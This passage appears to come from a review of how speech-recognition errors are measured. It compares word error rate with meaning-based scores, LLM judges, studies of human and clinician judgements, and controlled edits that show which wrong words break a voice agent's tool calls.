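For Chinese, SIER uses characters instead of words. SIER and WER have the same denominator, so subtracting SIER from WER gives the rate of errors that the judge labeled harmless. However, SIER gives serious errors no more weight than WER does. The missing "not" counts as one word in twelve, and in a fifty-word sentence it would count as one in fifty.

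Gu and colleagues also calculate the share of utterances with at least one consequential segment. On their recordings of Mandarin lessons and TED talks, the open-source Qwen3-ASR made consequential errors in 80.9% of utterances, while its SIER was only 6.1%. Grading each sentence as simply right or wrong would mark most of this system's output wrong and show little about how bad the errors were.

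To check the labels, Gu and colleagues had five people classify 600 differing segments and took the majority view as correct. They measured F1, which here combines precision (the share of flagged segments that people considered consequential) and recall (the share of consequential segments that the method flagged).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.214 | 0.910 | 0.331 |
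| SeMaScore | 0.261 | 0.910 | 0.384 |
| S²ER judge | 0.297 | 0.955 | 0.440 |
| Direct LLM judgement | 0.764 | 0.731 | 0.745 |
| SMART without context | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| SMART | 0.857 | 0.830 | 0.843 |

The comparison between SMART and the direct judgement is the most informative because both use the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The form raised F1 from 0.745 to 0.822, and the surrounding context added only 0.021.

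The low scores for the other methods are a less reliable measure of their quality, because BERTScore, SeMaScore and the S²ER judge were designed for whole sentences. BERTScore's F1 of 0.331 is also odd. Gu and colleagues say that about 30% of the segments were consequential, so flagging every segment would give a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.46. They also say that they gave BERTScore the threshold that maximised its F1 on these same segments, so it should have done at least that well. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but a precision of 0.214 suggests that BERTScore was flagging nearly everything.

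### Combining severity and number of errors

Lu and colleagues wanted a score that could be computed without calling a language model. They built SITAR by having large models grade errors in advance, then training a small model to reproduce the grades.

A program first finds the gaps, which are the places where the two transcripts differ. It uses runs of shared words as fixed points and merges neighbouring gaps that belong to one change. Each gap then goes back into an otherwise correct transcript, so that a model can grade it separately on a scale of three tiers. Tier 0 errors change only the wording, tier 1 errors change what the listener understands but not the intended outcome, and tier 2 errors change the outcome.

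In one of their examples, a speaker has not yet approved a draft. A transcription error that repeats the word "I" is tier 0. Changing "The figures look right" to "Most of the figures look right" is tier 1, because the draft still needs the speaker's approval. Changing "Do not send it to the client until I approve it" to permission to send it is tier 2.

The target score for a whole transcript is

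S = β + Q/3

The worst gap sets β, which is 0, 1 or 2, with a shift of 1/3 if the grading models disagreed by one tier. Q starts at 0 and rises towards 1 as the number of other gaps grows. For n gaps that are all in the same tier,

Q = 1 − ρⁿ⁻¹, with ρ = 10^(−1/6) ≈ 0.68

Lu and colleagues chose ρ so that seven gaps fill 90% of the available range. When a transcript has gaps in several tiers, the calculation starts at the lowest tier. Each tier's result is always less than 1 and counts as a fraction of a gap in the next tier up, so any number of gaps in one tier counts for less than a single gap in the tier above. For example, one tier 1 gap with six tier 0 gaps scores 1.097, and two tier 1 gaps score 1.106. Dividing by 7/3, the upper limit, puts the final score between 0 and 1. A single tier 2 gap scores 2 / (7/3) = 0.857, however long the transcript is.

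DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the gap between each pair of transcripts three times, and four GPT-5.6 agents reviewed the grades as a group. Lu and colleagues discarded transcripts on which the models disagreed too much and trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on about 10,000 pairs, mostly from call-centre conversations.

The test of SITAR used 30 English passages, with four edits made to each and combined into 11 versions. Two PhD students assigned tiers to the 120 edits and agreed on 90% of them. SITAR put two versions of the same passage in the expected order 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best, at 91%, when the versions differed in the number of tier 2 errors, and worst, at 65%, when they differed only in repetitions and in fillers, where mistakes matter least.

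The 84% is probably too high an estimate for new material. Lu and colleagues chose the 30 passages from 35 after looking at SITAR's own predictions, keeping those that best separated tier 1 from tier 2. When the students disagreed about a tier, one that a model had assigned earlier settled the disagreement. The students also graded only single edits, and the expected order of the versions came from SITAR's own rule for combining tiers. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether people would rank whole transcripts the same way.

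The small model also reproduces the formula imperfectly. Transcripts with one tier 2 error averaged 0.66 instead of the 0.857 that the formula gives without a shift, and those with one tier 1 error averaged 0.52 instead of 0.43. The model's scores for a misunderstanding and a wrong outcome are therefore closer together than the formula's.

### One wrong number under each type of score

Lu and colleagues mention a transcript in which "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty". One word out of three is wrong, so the WER is 33.3%. The table shows the scores that the formulas above give for this error. The similarity values are invented for illustration, and the judged scores assume that the judge recognises the changed time as a serious error.

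| Score | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Distance (0 is best) | 0.02 | Cosine similarity of 0.98 between the sentences |
| H_eval (0 is best) | 0.01 | Same similarity; "depart" and "fifteen" are the keywords |
| SeMaScore (1 is best) | 0.85 | Similarity of 0.95 between the two numbers; equal weights |
| Semantic-WER (0 is best) | 0.67 | Someone has tagged "fifteen" as a key entity |
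| Semantic-WER (0 is best) | 0 | No tag; word similarity above 0.6 |
| S²ER | Sentence fails | Judge answers no |
| SIER (0 is best) | 33.3% | Judge labels the segment consequential |
| SITAR target (0 is best) | 0.857 | Tier 2, since the traveller would miss the departure |

The vector scores rate the transcript as nearly perfect. Semantic-WER gives either a severe penalty or none, depending on whether the time is tagged. The tags in Roy's test data covered people, organisations, places and a miscellaneous group, so a time could easily go untagged.

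SeMaScore can also score a correct number below a wrong one unless the evaluator first converts numbers to a common format. If the system writes "fifty" for "fifteen", the words share four letters, so the spelling term is 4/7 and the segment scores 0.95 × 4/7 = 0.54. If it correctly writes "15", no characters match, so the segment scores 0 and the whole transcript scores 0.67.

The judged scores reflect the error better, but they depend on the judge's verdict. If the judge decides that the context makes the intended time obvious, SIER drops from 33.3% to zero.

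### Objections and replies

The main objection to vector scores is that one negation or digit can reverse the meaning of a sentence while hardly changing its vector. A small change in score is not a problem if the transcripts are still ranked in the right order, as when Semantic Distance ranked "the cat" above "a cap". Vector scores are therefore reasonable for comparing averages over thousands of ordinary sentences. But they sometimes get the order wrong, as with Maya's meeting, and multiplying all the scores by a constant would not fix that. This makes them a poor choice when a few critical words matter most.

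Judges recognise these errors more often, but they are slow and can give different answers to the same question. Parulekar and Jyothi report that a slang spelling might pass in one run and lose points in another, and that this happened more in languages with less training data. Repeated voting reduces the problem for S²ER. Over five runs, the standard deviation of its correlation with human judgments was at most 0.03. Three rounds of voting raised the overall correlation only from 0.854 to 0.863, and five or seven rounds did not raise it further.

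The choice of judge model matters more, because SIER depends on how many segments the judge flags, and judges with similar F1 scores can flag very different numbers. Gu and colleagues tried four models and describe SMART as relatively insensitive to the choice, since F1 stayed between 0.774 and 0.843. But GPT-5.6-Luna had a precision of 0.714 and a recall of 0.889, while GPT-5.5 had 0.868 and 0.733. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of flagged segments to truly consequential ones, which is 1.25 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 0.84 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Luna therefore flagged almost 50% more segments, and SIERs from the two judges would not be comparable.

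Training a small model to score transcripts reduces computation and makes the scores repeatable. SITAR scores a transcript in one pass and always gives the same result for the same pair of texts. Lu and colleagues contrast this with Answer Error Rate, a score based on answering questions about the transcript, which takes four language model calls per new pair. Parulekar and Jyothi also trained a smaller open model, Llama 3, to predict LASER's penalties. The trained model correctly classified 88.7% of 106 test word pairs, but only six of the nine minor errors.

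A fixed model also makes the same mistakes every time, and this one learned from labels that other models wrote. As a safeguard, Lu and colleagues kept only transcripts on which DeepSeek and GPT roughly agreed. This removes careless labels, but two language models can make the same mistake, and the filter also discards many of the hard cases. Their human check covers 120 edits, and a model's vote decided some of them. Parulekar and Jyothi used a better safeguard, correcting the model's labels by hand before training, but their human comparison for the trained model used only 17 sentences.

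## What people say a transcription error costs

The developers of the newer scores mostly checked them against small sets of human judgements, while other researchers have studied the judgements themselves. Their judges ranged from two eye doctors to 143 volunteers. The results conflict partly because some judges heard the recording while others only read the transcript, and because they answered different questions.

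### Finding decisions in a meeting

In *Automatic Human Utility Evaluation of ASR Systems*, Favre, Cheung and colleagues (2013) asked 98 participants to play a newly hired executive at a company that makes remote controls, who needs to learn what three design teams have decided. For each team, participants had 25 minutes to review a final meeting that lasted 32 to 48 minutes, using the video and a summary made up of transcribed utterances. Clicking on an utterance took them to that point in the meeting. Each participant worked with one summary from a human transcript and two from ASR transcripts. The four ASR systems had average WERs between 26.8% and 49.2%.

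Two judges had listed the decisions, and the arguments for and against them, with no time limit. Markers compared each participant's notes with this list and computed

score = 2 × decisions found + decisions partly found + arguments found − 2 × false decisions

Someone who found three decisions, part of a fourth and two arguments, but noted one decision nobody had made, would score 6 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 7.

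WER had effectively no correlation with the average score (0.017). The human transcripts did not always lead to better scores than the ASR transcripts.

This doesn't show that transcription errors are harmless. With three meetings and five kinds of transcript, the correlation rests on about 15 averages, too few to rule out a true correlation as strong as −0.5. Participants could also play the video, so a garbled line did little harm if it led them to the right moment. Participants also differed a lot. Favre and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a participant would find a given decision. Its most useful inputs were details of the task, such as who the participant was and which decision they were looking for. Removing every variant of WER from the inputs made little difference.

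Favre and colleagues argue that a test should imitate how people use transcripts, and that "human judgements of ASR accuracy are not ecologically valid" because people don't normally grade transcripts. But experiments like theirs are slow and expensive, and the later studies here asked people to grade or compare transcripts instead.

### Grading transcripts against the recording

Itoh, Kurata and colleagues (2015), in *A Metric for Evaluating Speech Recognizer Output based on Human-Perception Model*, tested how much hearing the speaker changes people's judgment of a transcript. Five students and researchers each graded 48 Japanese transcripts of short business messages on a scale from 0 (best) to 5, first from the text alone, as the recipient of a message would see it, and then again after hearing the recording.

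Listening improved 74 of the 240 grades and worsened 56. CER's correlation with the grades fell from 0.456 to 0.368. The raters agreed less with each other after listening (their average correlation fell from 0.765 to 0.645), so noisier grades may explain part of the drop. The correlation for an error rate counted in syllables, which ignores spelling, fell less, from 0.498 to 0.474. Japanese has many ways to write the same sounds, and the raters seem to have forgiven a wrong character when it sounded right.

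The largest study, *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2021), also used recordings. It collected about 71,000 ratings and 36,000 side-by-side choices for English dictation and voice commands. Raters called each transcript an exact match, useful, wrong or nonsense. "Useful" meant the transcript had errors but a downstream task could still succeed. In the side-by-side task, annotators could choose one transcript or call the two equal.

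WER had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, and CER had only 0.14. The original version of Semantic Distance reached 0.47, and a version that matches individual tokens, much as BERTScore does, reached 0.59. The order was the same for the side-by-side choices, but all the correlations were weaker. WER alone explained 12% of the variation in ratings and Semantic Distance alone explained 35%. Combining the two raised this to only 36%.

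These correlations are calculated on single utterances, so even the best measure leaves most of the variation between individual transcripts unexplained. Kim and colleagues don't report how often two annotators agreed, so it's hard to know how much better any measure could do.

### Choosing the better of two transcripts

Annotators' grading standards can drift during a session. Asking which of two transcripts is better reduces this problem. In *HATS* (2026), Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues collected 7,150 such choices from 143 French-speaking volunteers (the dataset first appeared in 2023). For each choice, volunteers read a reference transcript and two faulty transcripts from different ASR systems, without hearing the audio, and had to pick one. The instructions let them decide what "better" meant.

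The researchers picked hard pairs, including many with the same WER. For "encore du rock" ("still rock"), one system wrote "corps du rock" ("body of rock") and another wrote "encore du rok". Each transcript has one wrong word out of three.

Agreement between the volunteers was moderate. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

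With two options, two people who guess will agree about half the time, so a kappa of 0.46 means that two volunteers chose the same transcript for about 73% of the pairs. At least seven people judged each pair, and they were unanimous on 371 of the 1,000. This is how four measures did on those 371 pairs:

| Measure | Same choice as people | Tie | Opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 23% | 14% |
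| CER | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| Phoneme error rate | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| Semantic Distance (best version) | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The phoneme error rate compares the sounds of the two texts. It did better than CER even though the volunteers only read the texts. Bañeras Roux and colleagues suggest that people consider how a sentence sounds while reading it.

The researchers count a tie as a failure because the volunteers did choose between the transcripts. This explains much of WER's low score. When the two transcripts had different WERs, the volunteers preferred the one with the lower WER 82% of the time (63 out of 77). The equivalent figure for CER was 93%. CER also contradicted the volunteers on fewer pairs than Semantic Distance did. The researchers sought out pairs with equal WER, so an ordinary sample would probably contain fewer ties.

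Sharma and colleagues built an English counterpart, HATS-en, from audiobook recordings. They ran four ASR systems with WERs between 3.1% and 8.2% and sampled 1,000 pairs of transcripts at random. The 119 annotators, who again saw only text, chose the transcript that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand. They agreed with each other less than the French volunteers did, with a kappa of 0.31. On the pairs where they were unanimous, WER matched their choice 75.5% of the time and CER 86.3%.

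The best version of Semantic Distance did slightly better than CER, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues had also used the same human choices to pick that version from many combinations of model, layer and averaging method, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. CER takes almost no compute and is easier to interpret, so their recommendation to report it first, with Semantic Distance as a complement, is reasonable for material like theirs.

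The pairs in HATS-en were easier in one respect, because one of the two transcripts could be perfect, and an edit count always ranks a perfect transcript first. But a unanimous choice was weaker evidence of a real preference. Sharma and colleagues put the chance that annotators answering at random would all agree at 25%, which implies three annotators per pair. With seven annotators, the chance is 1.6%. Luck therefore produced more of the unanimous pairs in HATS-en, which would lower every measure's score.

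### Language models that choose for people

Several of the HATS researchers later tested whether a language model can make the same choices. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, they gave each model one worked example, showed it a reference and two transcripts, and asked it to explain its reasoning and pick a transcript. On the 371 pairs on which the volunteers were unanimous, GPT-4.1 agreed with them 94% of the time and Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, 92% of the time.

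This is a big improvement on WER's 63%, but ties inflate the gap. The best version of Semantic Distance reached 90%, so GPT-4.1 leads it by about 15 pairs. Over all 1,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 matched the majority 79% of the time, Semantic Distance 73% and WER 49%. No judge could do very well on all of them, because the volunteers split almost evenly on some pairs. Some models were poor judges. On the unanimous pairs, Gemma3-27B scored 72%, which is below CER, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored 50%, which is chance level.

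Bañeras-Roux and colleagues then compared these generative models with encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't generate text. Models that judged well did not always produce good vectors. Qwen3.5-35B matched the volunteers 92% of the time as a judge, but only 68% of the time when the researchers averaged its vectors to compute Semantic Distance. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did better as a source of vectors (83%) than as a judge (59%). An encoder designed for comparing sentences reached 90%, which makes it a strong choice when calling a large model for every pair is too expensive.

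The researchers also asked models to label single transcripts as identical, useful, bad or incomprehensible. HATS has no human labels of this kind, so the researchers could only compare the models' labels with Semantic Distance. GPT-4.1's labels had the strongest correlation, −0.66, and the "useful" and "bad" groups overlapped considerably. HATS therefore gives good evidence that a language model can choose the better of two transcripts, but little evidence that it can tell whether a single transcript is good enough.

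### What clinicians count as a serious error

A clinic needs to know whether its transcript is safe, even if another system would have produced a worse one. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) studied 298 patient utterances from 42 English conversations. Half of the conversations were real calls in which an automated agent followed up with patients after cataract surgery, and half were mock consultations with a general practitioner.

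Two ophthalmologists, with seven and eight years of postgraduate experience, read the reference and the ASR transcript along with the preceding turns of the conversation. They judged whether reading only the ASR transcript would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, choosing between no change, a change with minimal clinical impact and a change with significant clinical impact.

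The clinicians agreed on 79% of the utterances. Because most errors had no impact, chance would have produced about 54% agreement, so kappa was (0.79 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.54. Most disagreements were between no impact and minimal impact. The clinicians then met to settle on one label per utterance.

Ellis and colleagues compared those labels with 28 existing measures, after excluding 20 utterances that differed only in fillers such as "um". The absolute value of Kendall's coefficient was 0.21 for WER and 0.23 for both CER and BERTScore. The highest was 0.42, for a small model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Transcripts with significant impact had an average WER only 15 percentage points higher than transcripts with no impact.

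Ellis and colleagues give two examples in which clinicians judged the transcript with the lower WER to have more impact. In the first, a doctor asks a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips are swelling or their throat is closing up. The patient answers "Not throat", then says they can feel something in the lips. The transcript has "not so" instead, so it no longer rules out a dangerous allergic reaction. The clinicians labelled the impact significant, although the WER was only 11.8%. In the second, a patient asked about nausea says "no, no, been feeling fine actually", and the transcript reads "no no it's sitting fine actually". The clinicians saw no impact, although the WER was 33.3%. All 28 measures scored the harmless transcript worse. Ellis and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the failure, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

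### What 50 test cases can support

Ellis and colleagues also built an LLM judge to assign the three labels. They automatically refined the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 218 of the 298 utterances, using a scoring rule that heavily penalised calling a significant error harmless. They used another 30 to choose between prompts and tested the chosen prompt on the remaining 50.

The judge matched the clinicians' settled labels on 45 of the 50 cases, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 96%. Always answering "no impact" would have scored about 62%, well below the judge's interval. But 50 cases are too few to tell whether the judge is as good as a clinician. Before the clinicians settled their differences, one matched the final labels 94% of the time (interval 88% to 100%) and the other 80% (68% to 90%), and both intervals overlap the judge's. The comparison also favours the clinicians,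 because they wrote the final labels.

The evidence on serious errors is much more limited. The scores Ellis and colleagues give for each label imply that only 13 of the 50 test cases had significant impact and that the judge found 11 of them. It labelled at most one of the other two "no impact". The 95% interval for 11 out of 13 runs from about 55% to 98%, so the judge might miss almost half of the serious errors or hardly any. Narrowing the interval for overall accuracy to plus or minus three percentage points would take nearly 400 test cases, and doing the same for serious errors alone would take far more.

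The test cases also came from the same 42 conversations and the same two clinicians as the training cases, so the result doesn't show how well the judge would do in cardiology, for example, or with a doctor who has a different view of what counts as minimal. Agreement with the labels also varied by model. With the same prompt, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro over five runs, though the researchers had refined that prompt using Gemini.

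### Why clinicians and ordinary readers seem to disagree

Sharma and colleagues found CER useful, while Ellis and colleagues found that no existing measure reliably reflects clinical impact. Part of the conflict comes from how the studies count agreement. HATS and HATS-en report how often a measure's choice matches people's, mainly on pairs where people were unanimous. Kendall's coefficient subtracts the pairs a measure orders wrongly from those it orders correctly. Subtracting the opposite choices from the matching ones in HATS gives a roughly comparable number.

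| Measure | HATS, unanimous pairs | HATS, all pairs | Clinicians' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| CER | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Best meaning-based measure | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The comparison is approximate, because Kendall's coefficient can be calculated with different treatments of ties and the two studies used different language models for BERTScore. Still, removing the pairs on which people disagreed accounts for much of the gap. On the full set, WER agrees with ordinary readers almost as poorly as with clinicians. CER is the main exception, with a coefficient of 0.42 for readers and 0.23 for clinicians.

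Language doesn't explain CER's drop with the clinicians, because their conversations were in English, and CER has done better than WER in English too. Bañeras Roux and colleagues had wondered whether CER did well in French because the language has so many silent letters, but it also beat WER in HATS-en. Thennal and colleagues likewise found that CER matched human evaluations better than WER did in English, Arabic and Malayalam.

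The English ratings by Kim and colleagues are the outlier, since CER did much worse than WER there. Their annotators heard the audio, which Itoh and colleagues' experiment suggests hurts CER. But CER's correlation fell by only about 0.09 in that experiment, too little to explain the 0.14 correlation in Kim and colleagues' ratings. Bañeras Roux and colleagues proposed repeating HATS with audio, which would test the effect directly.

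The choice of transcripts matters more. Ellis and colleagues left out perfect transcripts and added extra utterances with a WER of at least 40%, so the average WER was 51% in utterances of about 11 words. A perfect transcript has a WER of zero and no clinical impact, so keeping them would have strengthened the correlation for every measure. Kim and colleagues kept them, which is why "exact match" was one of the grades. But HATS also left out perfect transcripts, and CER still did well, so leaving them out can't be the whole explanation.

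The effect of expertise is harder to assess, because none of these researchers gave the same transcripts to both clinicians and laypeople. In *Clinical BERTScore*, Shor, Bi and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians which transcripts of 149 medical sentences they preferred. A version of BERTScore that penalises clinically relevant mistakes more heavily matched those preferences better than WER did. This suggests that an automatic measure can follow expert judgement about preference, although the researchers had designed this one for medical text. Training a measure on medical text doesn't seem to be enough on its own for judging risk. BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings of text quality, had a coefficient of 0.37 with the clinicians' labels, and further training on clinical notes raised it only to 0.38.

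The best-supported explanation is the question raters were asked. Readers choosing between transcripts can weigh meaning, spelling and fluency together, and edit counts capture some of each. Ellis and colleagues told their clinicians to assign "no change" even when the meaning had changed, as long as the change concerned something like an address or an appointment. Their example of a change with minimal impact was a transcript suggesting that a patient who smokes the odd cigarette but doesn't vape does vape, since the patient is a smoker either way. They counted dropping "just a bit gritty" and "not" from a patient's answer about eye pain as significant. Even a perfect measure of changes in meaning would rank some of these cases in the wrong order, because it has no information about which facts affect treatment.

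### What a rating leaves out

A rating reflects what a person understood or expected, and a machine may respond differently to the same error. When Kim and colleagues' annotators called a transcript "useful", they were guessing that a downstream task could succeed. The researchers separately ran 10,000 transcribed commands through their own language-understanding system and tested how well each measure correlated with the system's mistakes in identifying the type of request. The correlations were 0.32 for CER, 0.33 for WER, 0.32 for the original Semantic Distance and 0.37 for the version that had best matched the human ratings. The wide gaps between measures in the human ratings had nearly disappeared. The commands averaged only 2.4 words, compared with 9.8 for the rated utterances, which may partly explain the difference.

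People and programs may also recover from errors in different ways. Favre and colleagues' participants could play the video when a line made no sense. A clinician who reads "not so" can notice that it is ambiguous, while an automated agent might ask the patient again, treat the answer as a denial of every symptom or carry on to the next question. The cataract calls came from a working service run by such an agent, but the clinicians labelled how the errors would change a doctor's understanding. Ellis and colleagues did not test whether the agent responded wrongly to the errors.

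## Controlled edits that show which errors change an action

Researchers can test how a system responds to a wrong word by putting that word into an otherwise correct transcript and comparing the results with and without the error. Voice agents suit this test because they act by calling tools (other programs), and a tool call is usually clearly right or wrong.

### One request, two edits

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) call their version of this test SpeechEvalX. For the request "Set the temperature to 22", the correct action is the tool call set_temp(22). One faulty transcript changes "the" to "a", and another changes "22" to "32". Each has one substitution in five words, so both have a WER of 20%. The same agent then processes each version of the transcript with the same instructions and settings.

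The agent still makes the right call when "the" becomes "a" in the transcript, but it sets the wrong temperature when "22" becomes "32". Although the agent followed the edited transcript correctly, its action is judged against the original request because the edit simulates a recognition error, not a change in what the user wants.

Both versions have the same sentence, the same number of edits and the same type of edit, so a difference in outcome can't come from a longer sentence or a noisier recording. It has to come from the word that changed. Wang and colleagues sort words into seven roles:

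- **Number:** a quantity, time, date or identifier that belongs in the tool call
- **Entity:** a person, place, organisation, product or account that belongs in the call
- **Negation:** a word such as "not" that affects whether or how the agent should act
- **Intent cue:** a word or phrase that determines which tool to call, or whether to call one
- **Other slot value:** any other detail that the call needs
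- **Function word:** a word such as "the" that the call does not depend on
- **Other non-critical:** everything else

The last two roles serve as controls. Two annotators labelled the roles in 120 requests without seeing the agent's responses, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.89).

### Losses by type of word

The full test uses 594 English requests from two existing benchmarks for voice agents. For 54 of them, the agent should not call any tool. Joint call accuracy is the share of requests where the agent either chooses the right tool and fills in every detail correctly, or correctly makes no call. The main agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

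| Transcript | WER | Joint call accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% |

The agent failed on 17.7% of requests even when given the reference transcript, and ASR errors raised the failure rate by another 7.4 to 10.4 percentage points.

For the matched edits, Wang and colleagues used the 210 requests in which they could make one unambiguous edit for every role. They counted the calls that an edit broke (H) and the wrong calls that it happened to fix (R), and computed

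loss = (H − R) / 210

Across 210 calls, editing a negation broke 58 and fixed 4, a net loss of 54 calls, or 25.7 percentage points. The test was repeated with a second agent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Role of the edited word | Calls broken | Calls fixed | Loss in points (95% interval) | Loss with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other non-critical | 5 | 2 | 1.4 (−0.5 to 3.8) | 1.0 |
| Function word | 8 | 2 | 2.9 (0.5 to 5.7) | 3.3 |
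| Other slot value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 (5.7 to 13.8) | 8.6 |
| Intent cue | 30 | 4 | 12.4 (8.1 to 17.1) | 10.5 |
| Entity | 40 | 4 | 17.1 (12.4 to 22.4) | 15.7 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 (16.7 to 27.6) | 19.0 |
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 (20.0 to 31.9) | 23.3 |

The roles ranked in the same order for both agents. The gap between the controls and the other roles is large, but the intervals for numbers and negations overlap, so the order of those two is less certain. When Wang and colleagues dropped matching, the average loss for the five roles that matter to the call rose from 17.3 points to 20.6, so an unmatched comparison would have exaggerated the effect.

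Of the 216 broken calls, 103 had a wrong value, as in the temperature example, and 48 had missing or invalid details. Another 42 used the wrong tool. In 17, the agent made the wrong decision about whether to call a tool, and the other six were malformed.

The 210 requests are probably unusual because each must allow an edit in every role, which requires a lot of detail. "Set the temperature to 22" contains no name or negation, so it seems not to qualify for the matched set. Simpler commands like this might be easier or harder to break.

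### Predicting which edits do harm

If a word's role matters, knowing it should help predict which edits break a correct call. Wang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to make this prediction, giving it more information in stages. They scored it by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen harmful edit than to a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

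| Information available to the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| WER, type of edit, length and benchmark | 0.62 |
| + distance between the transcripts' BERT vectors | 0.68 |
| + Semantic-WER | 0.70 |
| + whether the edit affected a critical word | 0.73 |
| + the word's exact role | 0.78 |

The last step improved the score by 0.05 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08). A specific label such as "negation" or "entity" is therefore more useful than just "critical". With every input, the model still ranks more than one in five pairs in the wrong order.

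Without retraining, the same model scored 0.74 on the Llama agent's failures with the exact roles and 0.69 without them. This suggests that the pattern holds for more than one agent, though Wang and colleagues give no interval for the gain. When they trained the model on requests from one benchmark and tested it on the other, the score fell to 0.72 in one direction and 0.70 in the other.

### Severe errors and common errors

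A matched edit measures how much harm an error does when it occurs, but not how often it occurs. To measure frequency, Wang and colleagues examined the errors the three ASR systems actually made on the 594 requests.

| Role affected | Transcripts with such an error | Failed calls | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 42 | 20 | 48% |
| Number | 104 | 35 | 34% |
| Entity | 128 | 37 | 29% |
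| Intent cue | 87 | 23 | 26% |
| Other slot value | 159 | 29 | 18% |
| Function word | 201 | 19 | 9% |
| Other non-critical | 236 | 17 | 7% |

Negation errors were individually the most dangerous, but they were rare. They were followed by 20 failures and errors in function words by 19, while errors in names and errors in numbers were each followed by almost twice as many as negations. An engineer who wants to prevent as many failures as possible should start with names and numbers, but one who mainly worries about an agent doing the opposite of what a customer asked should start with negations.

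Unlike the matched edits, these counts don't isolate causes. A transcript with several errors appears in several rows, so the effect of a wrong number may be attributed to a wrong "the" in the same sentence.

WER still ranked the three ASR systems in the same order as joint call accuracy. It counts many harmless errors, but this doesn't affect the ranking if every system makes harmful and harmless errors in similar proportions. With three systems, the two rankings can also match by luck, since there are only six possible orders. Gu and colleagues compared seven systems. The five open-source systems had the same order by ordinary error rate and by consequential errors alone. Of the two commercial systems, Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans had the lower error rate, 9.64% against 11.13% for Doubao, but slightly more consequential errors, 3.60% against 3.42%.

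### Edits that ASR might not make

Matching equalises the number of wrong words but not how likely ASR is to produce them. A system might often confuse "22" with "32" but almost never confuse some of the other edited pairs. Ranking the roles by failure rate gives the same order for real errors as for the matched edits, which is reassuring.

Wang and colleagues tested only two agents, both small models, on synthetic audio of English requests. A more capable agent might notice that a garbled name makes no sense, but it would have little reason to question a request to set the temperature to 32. Each test has one request and at most one expected tool call, so the agent can't ask the speaker to confirm.

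In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) repaired real transcription errors instead of inventing new ones. A small Whisper model made the errors on noisy synthetic recordings of meetings, interviews and court cases, and the researchers corrected one kind of word at a time. Four language models summarised the transcripts, answered questions about them and labelled utterances by type. A repair scored well if it improved the models' results a lot while lowering WER only a little.

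Which errors are harmless depends on the task. Repairing names gave the highest scores for question answering with all four models and for summaries with three of the four. Repairing only verbs usually helped much less, although the matched edits show that an intent cue, which is often a verb, matters for tool calls. Repairing function words and other minor words helped all four models label utterances, perhaps because words such as "do" and "what" mark a question.

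Shapira and colleagues also found that transcripts with about the same WER can lead to summaries of different quality. They repaired the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in very poor transcripts, which reduced WER from about 90% to 40%. GPT-4o-mini summarized these transcripts and unrepaired ones that also had a WER of about 40%, and an LLM judge much preferred the summaries of the repaired transcripts.

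### Eight ways to lose the meaning

The SpeechEvalX roles cover changes to words that an agent needs, but speech can lose its meaning in other ways. The eight failures below overlap. For example, a dropped "not" is both a negation error and an omission.

**Negation.** A sentence usually stays grammatical without its "not", so the error is easy to miss. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added noise to 272 simulated medical consultations. In one, the patient says "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the transcript of the noisy audio drops "don't". A language model writing notes from this transcript would record a rash that the patient denied. With steady background noise at an SNR of 5 dB, the share of consultations with at least one reversed finding rose from 19% to 40%, while WER rose only from 16.5% to 20.6%. One reversal is enough for a consultation to count, and the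 consultations averaged more than 11 minutes.

**Number.** Many numbers fit equally well in the same sentence, so the surrounding words don't help an ASR system choose between them. The unit can also change while the number stays right. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the distance a patient can climb before feeling breathless changes from "3 or 4 flights of stairs" to "three or four steps".

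**Entity.** ASR systems often replace names that are rare in their training data with something more familiar or a made-up word. *A Multimodal Dense Retrieval Approach for Speech-Based Open-Domain Question Answering* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2024) gives an example in which "what channel is young sheldon on" became "what channel is young shelternon". With the name wrong, a search has little text it can match to the television programme.

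A wrong intent word can send correct details to the wrong tool. In the "Feet down" example from Choi and colleagues, one wrong word changed both the action and the object.

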